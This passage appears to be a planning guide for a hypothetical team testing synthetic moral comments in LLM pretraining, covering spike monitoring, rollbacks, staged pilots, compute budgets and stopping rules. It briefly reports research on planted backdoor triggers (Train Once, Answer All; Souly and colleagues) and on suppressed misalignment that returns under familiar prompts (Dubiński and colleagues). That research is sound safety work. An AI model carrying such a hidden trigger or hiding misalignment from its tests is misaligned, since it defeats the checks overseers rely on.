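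Large gradients gave little useful warning of spikes in K2-Horizon's 375B run. An unusually large gradient was followed by higher odds of a spike within the next ten steps. Those odds rose by a factor of 1.8 or 1.9 for each standard deviation by which the gradient exceeded its normal size on a logarithmic scale. Gradients from 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable predictive value. Spikes began at roughly one step in 1,000 or fewer, so even an alarm set off by doubled odds would usually be false. The K2 team adds that the rise in the gradient just before a spike may be part of the spike itself.

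### Monitoring and rollback

Because the K2 team had so little warning of spikes, it relied on detecting them quickly and saving checkpoints often. Every 30 minutes, a program read the last 35 minutes of training losses from the 375B run, which were normally around 0.9. If ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the losses rose. A looser test sent engineers an alert without restarting the run.

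These thresholds work only while the normal loss stays the same. After the invented team changed the data mix for the second phase, the loss was still about 1.01 at step 50,000. With the old thresholds, the first condition would have been true almost always, and one noisy step could have triggered a restart. The team could avoid this by using z, which adjusts to recent losses.

Restarting from the latest checkpoint doesn't always help. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same point. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next four steps.

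A rollback to step 196,000 finally got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The program restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training moved on only after a rollback to step 200,000. The K2 team put no limit on restarts because a long series of them is a sign to engineers that the checkpoint is bad and someone needs to choose an earlier one. Having no limit makes sense only if an engineer is likely to notice soon, since every failed attempt uses compute.

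When rollbacks fail, a team can skip data as PaLM's developers did, but in an experiment on data, this changes what is being tested. At K2-Horizon's batch size, skipping 500 batches would remove 10 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the invented team's run, along with about 200,000 comments. The team would need to record which batches it skipped and leave the matching ones out of the control run.

A loss monitor can also miss a large change in ability. During midtraining of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint without a loss spike. It had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. If the invented team had tested the effect of its comments only at a checkpoint like the first, it could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

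### A bug found after a trillion tokens

Some software faults cause no spike or crash. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company developed SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model it planned to train on 11 trillion tokens. After 1 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than its developers expected.

The cause was a mistake in tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. Each GPU fills its own part of the matrix with random starting weights. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the GPUs sharing a matrix all used the same random seed, although each needed its own. The developers had to restart the run from the beginning.

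Identical seeds would have given the GPUs identical starting weights, so with two GPUs, half of the units in a layer could begin as copies of the other half. Two units with the same input and output weights get the same gradient, so training does little to make them different. The model still learns, but it behaves like a somewhat smaller one.

Its loss would fall smoothly, so a monitor for sudden rises would detect nothing. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* credits the discovery to rigorous comparisons of the model's progress, but the discovery still came late. Hugging Face had budgeted 384 H100s for about a month to train on 11 trillion tokens, so the lost trillion used about 25,000 H100-hours, more than Tice and colleagues used for one full run.

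The parallelism bug may also have affected the earlier choice of optimiser. Two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix, had done better than AdamW in tests with 1 billion parameters but diverged more often at 3 billion, so the developers chose AdamW. They later suspected that the bug had caused the extra divergence, but did not confirm it.

Another fault slowed the same run. The program that fed text to the GPUs built an index that grew with the number of steps and caused memory problems. Replacing the program fixed this. A short test could easily have missed the fault because the index would have been small.

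Small runs may miss a bug because they never use the faulty code. K2-Horizon's models with up to 7 billion parameters trained without tensor parallelism, while the 32B model split each matrix across two GPUs and the 375B model across eight. If the invented team plans to split its full model, it should split at least one proxy in the same way and check that the GPUs start with different weights. Early in the full run, for example after 25 billion of the 550 billion tokens, it should also compare the model's loss with the forecast from its proxy runs. A restart at that point would waste less than 5% of the planned compute.

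### How the comments could affect stability

The hypothetical team also needs to know whether its comments could make the run less stable. The evidence suggests that text can trigger a spike, depending on the model's state.

Chen and colleagues examined a short-lived spike in a 162-million-parameter model. The worst prediction was for the last part of the word "Commandery", where the loss reached 610. When they replaced the token just before it with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches only postponed the spikes.

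The 7B and 32B K2-Horizon models trained on identical batches at every step. The 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final history as the 32B model, and it needed 43 rollbacks rather than 13. Something other than the text must therefore have caused the difference.

These results don't rule out that the data affects how unstable training is overall. Molybog and colleagues observed that the severity of instability depends on both data and architecture, but they did not isolate the effect of data. In the 375B run, rollbacks became much less frequent after the K2 team changed the data mix. But the team also cleared Adam's running averages and warmed up the learning rate again at the same point, so the new mix may not be the reason.

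Comments could plausibly affect stability through Adam. If the team marks each comment with a special token that the model has rarely or never seen, Adam's second-moment estimate v for that token's weights will be very small when the comments first appear. Introducing comments suddenly in midtraining would therefore be riskier than including them from the first step.

Poor shuffling is another risk. At a 1% share, a K2-sized batch contains about 400 comments, and with random shuffling that number would vary by only about 5% from batch to batch. If the team forgets to shuffle, some batches could contain only comments. Counting the comments in each batch before training would reveal the mistake.

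The team can use the proxy runs to test whether the comments affect stability, with little extra compute. It already plans to train 50-million-parameter models on each corpus with 64 combinations of settings. It can include very high learning rates, log the largest attention logit and the average output logit, and see whether the models trained with comments fail at lower learning rates than their controls. If they do, the team should find out why before starting the full run. If they don't, the result is only partly reassuring, since Molybog and colleagues caution that spikes in small models may have different causes from those in large ones.

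## A staged plan from pilot to full run

The invented team now has a long list of checks, some of which take far more compute than others. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least and continue only while the comments keep working. Each step should also make the experiment more like the full run in one main respect, so that if the gain disappears, the team has some idea why.

### Seven steps

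| Step | What becomes more like the full run | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the pilot with matched controls, new seeds and new questions | Nothing yet, but the team learns whether the effect is real | Every difference between the pilot and the full run |
| 2. Mix the 300 documents with general text | Comments no longer fill the whole dataset | Realistic shares |
| 3. Vary count and share in a partly trained 7B model | The dose, and comments that a model writes in bulk | Other points in training |
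| 4. Continue training from two intermediate checkpoints | Unfinished weights, and time to forget | Training from random weights |
| 5. Pretrain small models at three or more sizes | Random starting weights | Full size and length |
| 6. Give all the finalists identical post-training | A finished assistant | The same result at full size |
| 7. Train the full model and its control | Everything | Whether a second seed would agree |

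The count-by-share grid needs up to 30,000 commented documents, so the team has to audit its comment generator before that step.

Unlike the grid, which varies the dose at one checkpoint, the fourth step keeps the share at 1% and varies the point in training. The team takes one checkpoint from a quarter of the way through pretraining and one from three quarters. It trains each for 4 billion tokens with comments, which takes 80,000 commented documents, and then for another billion without any. If the gain vanishes during that last billion at both checkpoints, the effect of comments placed early in the full run probably won't last unless later comments renew it.

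The team shouldn't abandon the project because of scores the small models got before post-training. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, post-training reversed the apparent effect of documents about misaligned AIs. Post-training the small models first takes far less compute than dropping a good idea and rediscovering it later.

### Ten experiments in one pretraining run

The small pretraining runs are the most expensive step before the full run, but several experiments may be able to share one. *Train Once, Answer All* put ten experiments into the pretraining of a single 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The experiments changed 3.7 billion of the run's 210 billion tokens (1.8%), and these changes were mostly spread evenly through the data. The paper also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

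The original OLMo 2 model served as the control. It had started from the same random weights and trained on the same batches, apart from the changes. The researchers only had to repeat the last 10% of its training, during which they lowered the learning rate to zero for both models.

Five of the experiments repeated published work:

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
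| Benchmark contamination | Test questions with answers, repeated 4 to 144 times | Scores rose by about 1 point with 4 repeats and 19 with 144 |
| Memorisation | Conversations that end in a secret string of tokens | The model leaked rare tokens most easily |
| Poisoning | Documents that teach a response to a trigger | The trigger made the model repeat its prompt or write gibberish |
| Verbatim completion | 1,000 memorised passages removed | The model still completed 74.4% of them word for word |
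| Forgetting | Whole batches swapped for others | The model learned each new batch briefly, then forgot much of it |

All five agreed in direction with the earlier findings, although the researchers didn't expect the exact numbers to match, since the models were different. The memorisation result originally came from fine-tuning, and it carried over to pretraining, where the same ranking of secret strings appeared.

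Three experiments were new. One replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic mathematics problems, which clearly improved the model's performance on such problems. In another, a program tested the model on some invented facts every 1,000 steps, then adjusted how often they appeared in the data. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly. The third tested a way of watermarking training data. The remaining two experiments only planted text for later research.

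Sharing a run is valid only if the experiments don't affect each other. The researchers tested this by taking the original model's checkpoint after 210 billion tokens and training it for 100 more steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated the process with each experiment's data in turn. This fills in a table whose entries are

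effect of experiment j on outcome i = (outcome i after training on j's data) − (outcome i without it)

If the experiments are independent, only the entries where i = j should be nonzero. An extra row shows the results of training the model on all the experiments' data together. Each row takes about 3 H100-hours.

The researchers first confirmed that the method could detect interactions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised the score on its harder companion, ARC Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among the experiments. The final loss on held-out text was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them, and accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without.

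This is good evidence that small, unrelated changes can share a run, but 100 steps may be too short to show an interaction that develops slowly. The researchers also didn't pretrain a separate model for each experiment, which would have tested this directly. The replications partly make up for that, although effects that agree in direction could still differ moderately in size.

The 1.5-billion-parameter run took 15 days on eight H100s, which is 2,880 H100-hours, or 288 for each of its ten experiments. The invented team could also save compute by sharing its small runs with groups that study watermarks or memorisation. But it couldn't test its 0.3%, 1% and 3% shares in one run, because all three would change the same behaviour in the same model.

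The team might get around this by varying the dose by subject, with many comments on deposits and few on nursing mistakes. But the team hopes that comments on deposits will also improve the model's judgment of nurses. That spillover would make the subjects harder to compare. The 100-step test would at least show whether the spillover happens quickly.

The ability in the mathematics experiment is another that small runs can miss, because it appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters.

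### When a checkpoint can stand in for a fresh start

Continuing from a checkpoint works best when the intervention adds text and its effect appears soon after the model trains on that text. A response to a trigger meets both conditions. Souly and colleagues got much the same result when they planted one in a half-trained model as when they trained from scratch.

Continuing training from an existing checkpoint works badly for testing an intervention that removes text. *Train Once, Answer All* had to leave the verbatim-completion experiment out of its interaction test because the checkpoint had already been trained extensively on the relevant passages, and withholding them for 100 steps had no significant effect on what the model had memorised. A team that wants to test filtering a subject out of its corpus therefore has to train small models from scratch.

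A checkpoint can also mislead when the text would have shaped how the network first learns to represent a concept. If the comments help mainly by teaching the model early on to distinguish harm from bad luck, a checkpoint that already makes this distinction will show little benefit. A late checkpoint from a run with a falling learning rate may instead exaggerate the effect, because its weights may be unusually easy to disturb. When *Train Once, Answer All* repeated its interaction test on a much later checkpoint, the interactions between benchmarks or experiments looked slightly stronger.

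The timing of the measurement also matters. In the forgetting experiment, the loss on a new batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then rose towards the loss of a model that had never trained on it. A test immediately after the last comment could measure an effect that is about to fade, so the fourth step ends with a billion tokens of ordinary text.

The team can use the 450-million-parameter models to check how far to trust its checkpoint tests. It will already have trained these models from scratch with and without comments. It can then take a half-trained control, continue training it with comments for 5 billion tokens, and compare the gain with the gain from scratch. Each continued run takes about 12 H100-hours. Close agreement at several comment shares would support using checkpoints to choose the share for the 7B model. If the gain is large from the checkpoint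 but absent from scratch, the team should give the checkpoint results little weight.

### A budget

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October 2026, and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, the 20,000 H100-hours of one full run cost $54,800.

The table uses $2.74 throughout. It takes the hours for the grid and the small pretraining runs from the earlier plans. The checkpoint step trains from two checkpoints, with and without comments, using two seeds each, for a total of eight runs of 5 billion tokens each. The budget allows 200 H100-hours to post-train each 7B model, including about 145 for supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens. The team post-trains the eight checkpoint models and the eight 1.35-billion-parameter models.

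| Step | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Pilots | 10 | $30 |
| 3. Count-by-share grid | 1,300 | $3,600 |
| 4. Two checkpoints | 1,450 | $4,000 |
| 5. Small pretraining runs | 10,700 | $29,300 |
| 6. Post-training | 1,900 | $5,200 |
| Synthetic comments | | $1,500 |
| 7. Full run and control, with post-training | 40,400 | $110,700 |
| Total | 55,800 | $154,300 |

The cost estimate for the comments is based on a price of $500 per billion synthetic tokens and 100 tokens per comment, with 15 million moral comments and 15 million control comments. Even at ten times that price, the comments would cost less than a third of one full run. The estimate excludes salaries and storage.

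The price of computing is a larger uncertainty. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour at the start of October. At that price, the full run and its control would cost about $182,000. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get discounts.

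A failed run costs more the later the team notices the problem. A bug found after 25 billion tokens wastes about $2,500 of computing, while the same bug found at the end wastes $54,800. If both runs finish properly and the comments have no effect, the team will have spent $110,700 to learn that. At this price, the trillion tokens that Hugging Face discarded when it restarted SmolLM3 would cost about $69,000.

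The first six steps cost about $42,100, excluding the comments, or 38% of the cost of the final step. On computing costs alone, they are worth running only if they have more than a 38% chance of preventing a wasted full run and control. The first four steps cost only $7,600, so a 7% chance is enough to justify them.

The small pretraining runs are therefore hard to justify on cost if the team only wants a single 7B model. More than half of their cost comes from the 1.35-billion-parameter models, which the team could drop if it is willing to rely on an untested forecast. The runs are much easier to justify for a larger model. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter run would cost about $3.8 million at $2.74 an hour, and all six steps together cost about 1% of that.

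### Stopping rules

The team should write down its stopping rules before it has any results, because it is easy to find a plausible excuse for almost any disappointing score. The thresholds below are illustrative. "Gain" means the lead over the matched control, in points, on the same 1,000 or so test questions.

| Check | Stop or pause if |
|---|---|
| 1. Pilot, ten seeds per model | The gain is below 3.4: stop |
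| 2. Pilot with 600 ordinary documents added, ten seeds | The gain is below 2: stop |
| 3. 30,000 commented documents at a 1% share, five seeds | The gain is below 1: stop |
| 4. After the billion tokens without comments | Neither checkpoint shows a gain: stop |
| 5. Small pretraining runs | Loss on ordinary text is more than 0.02 above the control's at the largest size: stop |
| 6. Models after post-training | The average gain is below 1, or general ability is down by more than 3 points: stop |
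| 7. Full run, after 25 billion tokens | Loss on ordinary text is more than 0.02 above the control's: pause and look for a bug |
| 7. Full run, at any time | The run needs a third rollback: pause and review the settings |
| 7. Full run, halfway, after brief post-training of a copy | The gain is below −9: stop |

With ten seeds and about 1,000 questions, the standard error in the first check is 1.7 points, so the 3.4-point gain needed to pass is two standard errors above zero. Comments with no effect would pass about 2% of the time, and comments with a true gain of 5 points would pass about 83% of the time.

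An equally strict rule at every step would reject too many good ideas. If comments with a real effect had an 83% chance of passing each of the first six checks, independently, they would pass all six only 33% of the time. The later thresholds are therefore lower. If the chance of passing each of the five checks after the first is 95%, the chance of passing all six rises to 64%.

The loss threshold of 0.02 is about 17 times the difference in loss caused by the ten experiments in *Train Once, Answer All*, even though they changed more of the data than the comments would. The comparison is fair only if the team also gives its two full models the same starting weights and the same order of ordinary documents. Otherwise, part of the gap in loss could come from the random seed.

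The halfway rule looks very lenient because the team has only one full run of each kind. With the assumed seed variation, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so a score 5 points below the control could easily be noise. The effect might also grow later in the run. The team can reasonably stop halfway for clear harm, but not for a weak result.

If the comments fail a check and the team finds a specific fault, such as a bad prompt, it can make one repair and repeat the check once with new questions. Without a limit, it could keep adjusting the comments until one version passed by luck.

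### When to skip steps

Skipping steps makes the most sense when the team plans to add the comments only in midtraining, because it can then start from an existing pretrained checkpoint, as Tice and colleagues did for their midtraining-only versions. Midtraining on 50 billion tokens takes about 1,800 H100-hours, or $5,000. The small pretraining runs cost nearly six times as much, so running the midtraining directly makes more sense than using them to predict its results.

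The team could run midtraining ten times, five with the moral comments and five with the control comments, for less than the cost of one full run. Five seeds per condition at the real model size would be much better evidence than an extrapolation. The team would still need the repeated pilot, the audit and a small version of the grid, to avoid wasting the midtraining runs on a useless dose. It would also need to include post-training, which can considerably weaken the effect of documents added in midtraining.

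If the team wants the comments throughout pretraining, a midtraining trial is a poor substitute for the full plan, because timing changed both the size and the direction of some effects in the alignment pretraining experiments.

The team can also justify more risk if it can undo the intervention. Returning to the checkpoint from before midtraining removes the comments' influence completely and loses only the training done since then. Fine-tuning the model until it passes the usual tests is much less reliable, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment suppressed this way could return when a prompt resembled the original training data. If comments have been in the corpus from the first step, the only sure way to remove their influence is to train again from random weights.

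Going back also helps only if the team notices the problem, so the team should keep the tests for side effects and for behaviour that depends on the style of the comments, even if it skips the small pretraining runs. These tests matter most before the team releases the weights publicly, since it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.
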